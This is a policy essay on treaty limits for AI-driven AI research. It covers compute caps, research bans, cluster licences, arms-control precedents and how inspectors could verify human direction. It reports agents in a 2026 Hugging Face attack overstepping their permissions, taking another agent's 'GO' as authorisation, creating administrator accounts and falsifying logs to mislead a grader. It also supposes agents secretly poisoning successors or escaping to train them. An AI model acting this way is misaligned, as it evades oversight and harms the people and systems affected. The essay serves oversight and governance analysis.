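*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to put such a ration into treaty language. The most detailed attempt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It has fifteen draft articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto its decisions.

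The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations used. Anyone may train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a state must first report the run and show the coalition's technical body all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. The draft bans anything above 10^24. It also bans further training of an existing model beyond 10^23, including any model that predates the agreement. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

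These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would start at 10^25, ten times the threshold for MIRI's ban. People could keep using existing models, but no laboratory could train another general-purpose model on that scale.

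Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Under their draft, the coalition also avoids arguments about intent by assuming that any developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence.

To make the limits enforceable, states would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, into declared facilities. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards and check how the declared chips were being used. The largest exempt cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach the banned size of 10^24.

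### Which research would the draft restrict?

Models can also improve through better algorithms, with no increase in computation. The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would "significantly" raise the abilities of general-purpose systems towards superintelligence, or "dramatically" cut the computation needed to build them;
- methods for spreading training across many places, or for evading the limits;
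- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. It would monitor controlled work, and states could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay unrestricted.

"Significantly" and "dramatically" cause the same trouble as "greatly" in the Sanders and Casar bill. Researchers also often don't know how much a new method will help until they have tried it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Under such a ban, its inventors could have learned only afterwards that they had done something prohibited. The draft calls for states to set up secure channels for reporting such accidental discoveries.

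The research rules apply whether a person or an agent does the work, since a state must neither conduct prohibited research nor allow it. But the draft contains little else about AI systems that do research, because it aims to stop progress before such systems exist. Scher and colleagues explain that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. They also think checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much.

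That judgment now looks out of date. METR has since attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. If the agreement took effect now, laboratories would keep models that can already do a good deal of AI research, and the draft doesn't limit how much they could run them. When Scher and colleagues republished the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still called it technically sufficient "if implemented today", but they also warned that advances in AI could weaken it. By their own reasoning, the case for controlling inference has become much stronger.

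*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives an example of a treaty limit that would cap training at 10^27 operations and inference at 10^20 operations per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. The training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, so it would leave far more room for new models. A treaty's effect depends heavily on where such caps are set, and there is no known danger level from which to derive them.

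### How a cap leaks

A cap on computation becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run at a cap of 10^24 operations could achieve after one year what would have taken 3 × 10^24 at the start, and after two years what would have taken 9 × 10^24.

To hold abilities constant, the coalition would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 1.2 × 10^22 after four, which is close to the level where monitoring starts. The 16 undeclared chips would also matter more. At the start, they need two years to do the work of a 10^24 run. After two years of progress, they could reach the same ability in 81 days, and after four years, in nine days.

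The threefold rate describes the years before agents did much of the research. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the computing power needed for a given result would fall ninefold each year. After two years, a run at the cap would be equivalent to one using 8.1 × 10^25 operations at the original efficiency. So the cap would fail fastest if AI were speeding up AI research, which is the situation it is meant to prevent.

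MIRI's research ban is supposed to slow this down. The head of the technical body could also lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. Miotti, who thinks governments can monitor today's large data centres, conceded in Persuasion that the resources needed for superintelligence could shrink so much within a few years that monitoring would become impossible.

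Many small experiments can also add up to a large advance. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, a declared cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^22 operations in about 17 minutes. Agents could keep every run just below that size and complete about 85 a day, or 31,000 a year, without needing an inspector's approval for any of them. Small runs don't always predict what will work in a large model, but laboratories use them to test most ideas. The research ban would still forbid some of these experiments, so inspectors would have to work out what each one was for, which counting computation was supposed to avoid.

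An agent could also improve its scaffold, the instructions and tools around the model, without a training run. The draft's list of approved techniques applies only to methods that change a model's parameters, so it leaves out prompting. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for new prompting methods that make old models much more capable, but these methods would not count toward the training cap.

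### ControlAI's ban on AI improving AI

Miotti's group, ControlAI, would stop agents from doing this work at all. *A Narrow Path*, its plan for preventing superintelligence for twenty years, starts with laws and institutions that countries would set up immediately. One of its conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". A later ControlAI brief says that "AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems", and that this applies particularly to systems that people did not write directly. The plan calls these "found systems" because training finds them. They include every modern language model.

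The rule makes no exception for approved work. It is much stricter than the Beijing red line and would forbid most current research at Anthropic and OpenAI, including the agent that speeds up an engineer's training code. The blogger starship006 (2024) objected that the plan's conditions were costly and would be unpopular. That objection is stronger now because laboratories have much more to lose.

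A commenter on *A Narrow Path* thought its main weakness was that regulating large data centres is a difficult way to block better algorithms. The rule on AI improving AI would close that gap if states obeyed it. But a chip's activity doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote the code it is running, so inspectors would have to find out who did the work, as they would under a rule about human direction.

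The table compares this rule with MIRI's draft.

| Case | MIRI's draft | ControlAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent speeds up training code | Permitted, unless the gain is large enough to count as restricted research | Forbidden |
| 2. Agents run experiments, people choose what goes in | Permitted within the training limits, unless the experiments count as restricted research | Forbidden |
| 3. State-ordered loop with no human decisions | The same as case 2 | Forbidden |
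| 4. Agent secretly alters its successor | Forbidden if the change is undeclared, but inspectors would have to notice it | Forbidden from the start, because agents could not work on successors |
| 5. Agent trains a successor on its own | Forbidden above 10^22 operations, and detectable only if someone monitors the chips | Forbidden, with no way of detecting it |

MIRI's limits do not distinguish the first three cases by who is in charge. A minister's order is not enough for a state to run the loop, because any sizeable run also needs the signature of the rival's inspector. This is an advantage over an approval rule. But a laboratory where people make every important decision faces the same limits as a programme where they make none. The cap also may not restrict the engineer in case 1, because the number of operations stays the same if her agent makes them run twice as fast.

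The draft handles secret alterations surprisingly well. A developer must hand over the code and data before a monitored run and report any changes during it, so an agent that secretly changed the recipe halfway through would break the rules. But inspectors might approve an alteration that the agent had hidden in the original submission.

An escaped agent that took over a declared data centre would be using monitored chips. A network of hijacked office computers could also fall under the draft, which covers chips that "are networked to perform workloads together", but whoever hijacked them would be unlikely to declare it. Training across scattered machines is slow with present methods, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research into improving them.

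### Licences for research clusters

Many people at the laboratories want a way to slow AI development without committing to a halt. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The letter later reached 1,324 signatories, and Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the world lacks such tools (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

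The signatories wanted the "option to buy time", according to the letter reproduced in Reece (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. They did not specify the tools, and "automated AI development" could cover anything from an engineer's coding assistant to a loop that no person steers.

A treaty could license declared research clusters. Each state would declare the clusters where agents may run AI experiments, much as states declare facilities to chemical weapons inspectors. The licence would limit how much computation a cluster may use in a given period. Other large clusters could run finished models for customers, but could not train new ones or test training methods. MIRI's draft already contains the main parts, including a register of clusters and a category of controlled research,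 though MIRI intends them to support a halt.

A licence could limit a laboratory's total computation instead of the computation in each run. A licence for 10,000 H100s over 90 days would allow about 7.7 × 10^25 operations on the same assumptions about chip speed. The laboratory could use them for a few big runs or thousands of small ones, so it could not avoid the limit by splitting up the work. Like an approval, the licence could lapse with each new model, and it could require that people choose which model leaves the cluster. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that would run only a licensed amount of training or inference and then stop until someone renewed the permission. Such chips would prevent a state from secretly exceeding its allowance, provided that it could not tamper with them.

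Better algorithms would still get more out of each licensed operation, so the allowance would have to shrink over time. Governments would find these cuts hard to accept after their laboratories had built the clusters.

They would also have to decide who issues the licences. If each state licensed its own clusters, a government could give the loop in case 3 as much computation as it liked. If the rival had to approve each licence, it could delay a competitor's best projects and learn about them from the applications. Fixed allowances would avoid both problems, but equal ones would favour the side with fewer chips, and ones proportional to existing stocks would preserve the leader's advantage. Still, negotiators know how to bargain over quantities, but not over "human direction".

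The licence would need to cover research agents' inference too. Otherwise it would place no limit on research labour. A laboratory could run 100,000 agents on an ordinary commercial cluster to design experiments and analyse the results, and use its licensed chips only for the experiments most likely to succeed. To prevent this, inspectors would have to distinguish an agent planning AI experiments from one writing a customer's accounting software, although both run on the same model and chips.

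## How do arms-control treaties separate allowed from forbidden versions of one activity?

Chemical weapons inspectors already deal with equipment that works equally well for lawful and unlawful purposes. A plant that makes pesticides, which governments want to keep, may also be able to make nerve agents. Advocates of AI limits often look to weapons treaties, as Casar does with the nuclear non-proliferation agreements. Drafters of a self-improvement ban could learn more from the treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests, which separate lawful from unlawful activity in very different ways.

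### Biological weapons: a test of purpose

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins unless "prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes" justify both the type and the amount (*Biological Weapons*, UNRCPD, a United Nations regional disarmament centre). A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not enough to fill bombs, because no peaceful purpose would justify that amount.

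The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't list banned germs or set maximum amounts, so it is short and covers organisms that nobody could have made when it opened for signature in 1972. It has 189 parties, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. But it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto.

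The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran a large biological weapons programme. Part of it operated under Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation for vaccines and medicines that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a breach, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from insiders, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, who defected in 1989. When American and British experts visited some of the institutes in 1991, their hosts described the work as defensive. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the following year that the programme had been offensive.

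The programme was illegal on any reading of the treaty, but this was hard to prove. Much of the work weapons scientists do with anthrax is also done in vaccine research, so outsiders couldn't disprove the claim of a peaceful purpose. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

### Chemical weapons: purpose, amount and place

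The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines what it bans by purpose. Article II treats toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons unless a state intends them for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Those purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The same rule therefore applies to a newly invented poison, even if it is on none of the treaty's lists.

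The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits quantities of the most dangerous substances. Its Schedule 1 lists nerve agents such as sarin and a few other poisons. A state may use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, may never hold more than 1 tonne in total, and may not acquire more than 1 tonne in a year. The rules, set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, also limit where a state may make them.

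| Place of production | Purposes | Limit per year | Declarations and inspections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per state | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | Within the national total of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One further facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg each | Yes |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each | No |

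At the main facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The equipment may not be set up for continuous production. These rules limit how much a state could make if it suddenly decided to cheat, regardless of what it makes today.

The state must also send the inspectorate the facility's location, diagrams and an inventory of equipment at least 180 days before work begins. Every year it declares what it made, used and stored, and separately what it expects to make next year. Inspectors visit the site and monitor it with their own instruments. The state must give 30 days' notice of any sale abroad, except for medical shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a poison found in shellfish.

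Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have been better at checking the stockpiles states declare than at dealing with what states hide. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes in all. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave them up under international supervision. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had since used sarin and chlorine, and in 2021 the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that is not on any of the convention's lists, so its use as a weapon is illegal under the convention only because of the purpose test, which bans toxic chemicals unless they are intended for permitted purposes.

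The 2018 poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury exposed another gap in the lists. The nerve agent belonged to a group known as Novichok, which was not on Schedule 1, although using it as a weapon was already illegal under Article II. In 2019 the parties added three families of chemicals and one single chemical to the schedule, the first amendment since the convention took effect 22 years earlier, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). A list of restricted AI research methods would probably be out of date within months.

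The convention also lets a state demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another state, but no state used this power in the convention's first 25 years. Formally accusing a country strains diplomatic relations, and a search that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser. A right to inspect on suspicion may therefore not lead to many inspections under an AI treaty.

### Nuclear tests: a ban on an undefined event

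The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans nuclear explosions regardless of their purpose. Article I, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion".

The words "any other" extend the ban to explosions that a state calls peaceful. Negotiators of the 1963 partial test ban had already seen that a state could call a nuclear explosion peaceful and still learn something of military value from it. According to the official American analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, China spent much of the 1990s talks trying to keep a right to peaceful explosions. It eventually gave up this demand in return for a clause that lets a review conference reconsider the question by consensus.

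The treaty also leaves "nuclear explosion" undefined. American officials decided at the start that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. Many activities release nuclear energy without an explosion, including power generation and laser fusion of tiny fuel pellets. So do some "subcritical" experiments, in which scientists shock plutonium with ordinary explosives but the chain reaction dies out. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the negotiators instead shared an understanding that the ban covers any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. In a supercritical reaction, each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split.

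States still endorse that standard in public. The Arms Control Association (2019) quotes Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, who wrote in 2017 that the treaty bans nuclear explosions "whatever the yield". When the United States carried out a subcritical experiment in May 2024, a Russian diplomat said it did not contradict Russia's understanding of the term, TASS reported.

They still accuse one another of breaking it. In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was "probably" not keeping to zero yield. Russia's foreign ministry called this "absolutely groundless" and told the United States to ratify the treaty, according to The Japan Times (2019). The American official Thomas DiNanno went further in February 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). He said that Russia had conducted supercritical tests and that China had conducted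 a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and concealed it by "decoupling". Decoupling means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, which weakens the tremor. China called the charge a pretext for the United States to resume testing. In March Russia's mission in Vienna said the American claims had no factual basis, according to TASS's *Claims of Russian, Chinese nuclear trials not supported by facts*.

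The treaty's monitoring network could not settle the matter. By February 2026, 307 of its 337 planned facilities had been certified. They detect tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the network, stated that it can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. On the day in question, the network recorded two events 12 seconds apart, both far below 500 tonnes, and the CTBTO said it could not determine the cause from its own data.

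Christopher Yeaw, another American official, told reporters there was "very little possibility" that the tremor, which he put at magnitude 2.75, was anything but an explosion, according to RFE/RL. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion and no unusual activity in satellite images of the Chinese test site, GPS Daily reported. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* pointed out that the State Department's own compliance report of April 2025 had not mentioned Chinese testing. The lack of conclusive evidence does not clear China, because a well-hidden small test might look the same.

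Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The United States and China have signed but never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Meanwhile, the suspicions are weakening the ban. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, citing secret Russian and Chinese tests, and Yeaw has said that Washington won't hold itself to a strict zero yield. Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said in November 2026 that his country would take "proportionate" countermeasures if others tested (Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*).

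The missing definition probably explains less of this dispute than it seems to. A definition would help if the three governments openly disagreed about whether a tiny supercritical test was legal. They say it is illegal, and they disagree about whether it happened. Better instruments may narrow that gap. On 30 September 2026 American scientists set off ordinary chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, the NNSA (2026) announced. (The NNSA is the agency that looks after the American nuclear arsenal.)

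### Three illustrative clauses for AI

The three clauses below adapt these approaches to AI-driven AI research. They are illustrations, and no government or campaign group has proposed them.

- On the biological model: "No party shall use AI systems to develop AI models of types, or on a scale, that have no peaceful justification."
- On the chemical model: "Parties shall ensure that AI agents develop AI models only for peaceful purposes, within a yearly allowance of computation, and at declared facilities open to inspection, except in laboratories that use less than a small fixed amount."
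- On the test-ban model: "No party shall carry out any recursive self-improvement of AI systems, and each party shall prevent it at any place under its jurisdiction or control."

| Case | Biological model | Chemical model | Test-ban model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent speeds up training code | Permitted | Permitted within the allowance, at a declared facility | Permitted, if the parties agree that such help is not self-improvement |
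| 2. Agents run experiments, people choose what goes in | Permitted | Permitted on the same conditions | Disputed |
| 3. State-ordered loop with no human decisions | Permitted, if the state has a peaceful aim | Permitted on the same conditions | Forbidden, though the state may deny that its loop qualifies |
| 4. Agent secretly alters its successor | Missed, because the state's purpose is still peaceful | Missed, unless the alteration changes a declared amount | Disputed |
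| 5. Agent trains a successor on its own | Missed, because no state is using the agent | Forbidden, unless the agent stays below the exempt amount | Forbidden, and the state must prevent it on its territory |

The biological model fits AI research worst. A purpose test works against germ weapons because their makers intend harm and large quantities are evidence of that intent, since no vaccine programme needs tonnes of anthrax. A government running the loop in case 3 might sincerely want new medicines and a richer economy, but the loop could still outpace anyone's ability to check it. The scale of the research wouldn't reveal harmful intent either, because a company could find a commercial use for any amount of AI research.

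MIRI's draft agreement presumes a forbidden purpose once a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation. This is harsher than the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state can defend an unlisted chemical by showing what it is for. It is also much easier to apply, because inspectors only need to know the amount of training.

The chemical weapons model would give inspectors the most to check. Declared sites, yearly allowances, advance notice and a cap on equipment all have plausible equivalents in data centres, and the licensed research clusters that a treaty could create would work in much the same way. But the rule of one main facility per state would not carry over. States accept it for sarin because almost nobody needs the chemical, whereas in AI research it would require Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to share one main facility.

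The exemption for small laboratories would be harder to apply to AI. The drafters could set a permanent limit of a hundred grams because that much sarin is as dangerous today as it was in 1997. But a fixed amount of computation achieves more each year, so an escaped agent in case 5 could eventually do dangerous work without reaching the threshold where the rules begin.

Two parts of the test ban would be worth copying even if the main clause were not. Parties must "prohibit and prevent" explosions at any place under their jurisdiction or control, including those by private groups. For case 5, a similar duty would make each state responsible for computers on its own soil, though if an agent spread across hijacked machines in thirty countries, all thirty would share responsibility for it. The treaty also forbids "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" an explosion elsewhere.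 According to the American analysis, a state may not give a company the money and technology to carry one out on its behalf. A similar clause would bar a government from paying a laboratory in a country outside the treaty to run a self-improvement loop for it.

Negotiators also rejected a ban on preparing to test, partly because preparations were too difficult to define and too costly to verify. The United States also wanted to be able to resume testing if it left the treaty. This isn't a strong precedent for Schlangen's objection that the Sanders and Casar bill bans AI systems for what they could do. A state that prepares a nuclear test and then carries it out has done only one test, and other states can respond, but a state that keeps a system able to run the self-improvement loop could do several generations of research before anyone noticed.

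The flat ban fits case 3 best, but only if states share an understanding of "recursive self-improvement", as the test-ban negotiators did of "nuclear explosion". One possible definition is Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, that the combined feedback from better algorithms and more capable models must exceed one. This resembles the physicists' threshold of more than one further split per splitting atom, but mostly in form. Physicists can calculate whether a chain reaction will grow from the mass, shape and density of a piece of plutonium, while Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate the AI feedback from rough reports of how much faster engineers work. A government could claim that its feedback was below one, and its rivals would have no equivalent of a seismograph to disprove it.

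Like a speed limit, that threshold also has nothing to do with who is in charge.

### Why initiative is harder to inspect

Inspectors can weigh a chemical, and they can often find traces of it in soil, blood or the seals of a reaction vessel after the owner has cleaned up. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and may release radioactive gas. Even the Soviet anthrax leak left evidence, and the pattern of deaths downwind of the laboratory eventually helped to discredit the Soviet claim that tainted meat was the cause.

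A design decision has no mass and leaves no physical residue that would show who made it. Two training runs can use the same code, data and chips and produce identical weights, even if a researcher designed one and an AI agent designed the other. Counting the operations would show only that both runs were the same size. Any evidence of who chose the design would be in messages, logs and people's memories, and the laboratory under suspicion controls all of those.

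Negotiators of earlier arms-control treaties never had to ask whether a banned activity had started itself, because people decide to conduct nuclear tests and build nerve-agent factories. Talks on autonomous weapons raise a related question but have not yet produced a binding treaty on it. Inspectors have sometimes had to ask whether an event had a human cause. Seismologists try to tell explosions from earthquakes, and investigators in Sverdlovsk had to determine whether an anthrax outbreak was natural or caused by a leak.

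In those disputes, a state clears itself by showing that no person caused the event. Under a ban on self-improvement without human direction, it would clear itself by showing that a person directed the work, which is much easier to fake. China could not have turned an explosion into an earthquake after the fact, but a laboratory accused of running an unsupervised loop could name a research director, backdate approvals and find someone to claim they made the decisions.

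## Could inspectors inside a laboratory tell who directed the research?

Suppose the laboratory wants inspectors to reach the right answer and opens its offices, computers and staff to them. The inspectors would have five main kinds of evidence: signed approvals for training runs, records of each model's ancestry and training data, logs of what agents did, the reasoning that agents write out as they work, and interviews with staff. The table lists what inspectors could learn from each kind if it were complete and accurate.

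| Case | Approvals | Ancestry records | Action logs | Written reasoning | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent speeds up training code | An engineer accepted the change | Which models trained on the new code | What the agent changed and tested | Whether the agent kept to the request | Whether the engineer understood the change |
| 2. Agents run experiments, people choose what goes in | People set the budget and chose what went in | Which results went into the model | Which agent started each experiment | Why agents chose those experiments | How people picked among the results |
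| 3. State-ordered loop with no human decisions | One order, then nothing | Each model came from the one before | Nobody stepped in between generations | Why the systems chose each successor | Nobody can explain the choices |
| 4. Agent secretly alters its successor | Someone approved the model, unaware of the change | The declared recipe, without the change | The change, if someone looks for it | The agent's aim, if it wrote that down | Staff knew of no change |
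| 5. Agent trains a successor on its own | No approval exists | The successor is missing | Perhaps the escape, but nothing after it | Perhaps a plan to escape | At most, odd behaviour that staff noticed |

Case 3 would be easy to recognise, though a government hiding such a loop would be unlikely to let inspectors in. In case 5 the successor is training somewhere else, so inspectors searching the laboratory could at most learn where the agent came from. Cases 2 and 4 are harder because people make decisions in both, and inspectors have to work out how much those decisions influenced the research.

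### What a signature proves

A signed approval proves that someone with authority agreed to a training run, but inspectors would first have to check that a person gave the approval. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents doubted that it was allowed to run code on the company's systems, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" on a message board the agents had set up. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

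METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a malicious change that one agent proposed to Hugging Face's code. An AI system METR was using to analyse the records suggested that this was less worrying because the agent had approval from the board, which meant from other agents.

An account name doesn't prove that a person was using the account, either. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Treaty approvals would need something that an agent can't supply, such as a physical key or a witnessed signature.

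Even a genuine signature may be a formality. Suppose agents consider 200 possible experiments, drop 195, and show a research director the other five with a recommendation. She thinks for an hour and picks one, but the agents have already made most of the selection. Directors of ordinary laboratories also choose from their junior staff's shortlists and are still regarded as in charge, but they could usually have drawn up the list themselves and can tell when something is missing. If agents understand the field better than their director does, she may not notice what they left out.

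To judge whether the director makes real choices, inspectors could check how long she spends on each decision, how often she rejects a proposal, and whether she ever asks for an experiment that wasn't proposed to her. A low rejection rate is ambiguous, since the proposals may be good. With the laboratory's consent, inspectors could plant a few bad proposals and count how many she approves, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. This would measure the director's attention but not her influence over the good proposals.

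### How many choices can people review?

Anthropic runs 30,000 agents at any one time on its main internal platform. If each makes ten consequential choices a day, such as abandoning an experiment or changing a dataset, together they make 300,000. If 1,000 people review 50 choices each, they cover 50,000, or one in six. In an eight-hour day with no other work, they could spend a little under ten minutes on each choice. Covering every choice would require 6,000 reviewers at that pace, or 1,000 reviewers spending about a minute and a half on each.

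The result depends heavily on which choices count as consequential. If only one choice per agent per day counted, the same 1,000 people could review all 30,000 and spend 16 minutes on each. If a hundred counted, they would review one in sixty. A laboratory could honestly report higher coverage by counting fewer choices as consequential, so a treaty would have to define which choices count.

If people in case 4 pick choices to review at random and recognise half the unrequested alterations they see, an alteration that takes a single step has a one-in-twelve chance of being discovered. If it takes ten steps, and reviewers could recognise any of them, the chance rises to 1 − (11/12)^10, or about 58 percent. An agent trying to avoid notice would pick steps that look ordinary, so 58 percent is probably too high.

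Laboratories use software to find the riskiest choices instead of reviewing at random, which can improve these odds a great deal. Anthropic's automated screening of transcripts passes only about 50 a week to human reviewers. But if a successor has learned to behave in ways that the software misses, the reviewers will never see the evidence.

### A model's family tree

A good ancestry record would list each model's starting weights, its training data and whatever produced that data, the code, and the systems that graded the results. Inspectors could then count the generations between one human decision and the next, which is the most useful thing to know about case 3. They could also see that one model had helped to train another, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with Luna, even if the company's safety document left it out.

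A laboratory may not have this information ready. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI needed to find every model related to the internal research model that had done most of the damage. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked away the weights. On 25 July the company stopped training and running models derived from it. It then found another little-used checkpoint from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI was in a hurry and had strong reason to be thorough, so its search probably gives a fair picture of how well a leading company could trace its models in the summer of 2026.

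Ancestry records, which cover weights and training data, would also omit some kinds of influence. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and the records would not include that contact. They also would not show the link if a person read one model's report and typed its main suggestion into the plan for the next model.

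For case 4, inspectors could detect a crude alteration by comparing the declared recipe with the data and code that the laboratory actually used. But if an agent assigned to write training examples slanted some of them, the record would still be correct, and inspectors would have to guess at the effect from millions of examples. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists a model poisoning its successor among the risks that can arise long before release, when tests of the finished product come too late. METR's July investigation did not examine whether the research model might have influenced later products, for example by generating their training data.

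### What agents did and what they wrote

METR's work at OpenAI is the closest thing so far to this kind of inspection. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on site. They studied about 1,200 agents that had used the message board and tried to reconstruct what the agents had done and why.

They worked mainly from transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, the company supplied 1,196 from a broader search for any agent that had used the board. To estimate how much was still missing, METR drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Treaty inspectors could adapt this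 test by picking changes they know entered a model and checking whether the logs record what caused them.

Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. They wrongly believed a grader would read the transcripts, and they were experimenting with ways to mislead it. All the falsified entries METR found were small trials and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out that some agents had edited their logs without leaving a sign. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record AI behaviour as carefully as critical security systems.

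Falsified logs would matter little in cases 1 and 2, because the agents have been given the work and have no obvious reason to hide who started an experiment. In case 4, the log may be the only record of the alteration, and the agent that made the alteration would have a motive to delete that record.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had to have AI agents do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they missed data, invented differences between datasets, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and METR wasn't confident it would have noticed if they had lied. Inspectors who used a laboratory's own models to examine that laboratory would have the same worry, and outside models might be worse at the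 job.

METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of AI in this work, which OpenAI supplied for free. The records covered roughly 1,200 agents over five days. At the same rate, reading everything that 30,000 agents did in a year would cost around $700 million. That is probably too high, because the July agents were unusually prolific, but inspectors would still have to read only a sample of the records.

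An agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it writes for itself before it acts. This text can be frank. During the attack, one agent wrote that what the group was doing was "potentially outside intended scope", and then continued. In case 4, such a passage might be the only evidence that an alteration was deliberate. OpenAI calculated that the monitoring system it now uses to read this text would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the monitors weren't running on those evaluations. OpenAI also improved them during the investigation with the benefit of hindsight, so they may do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour.

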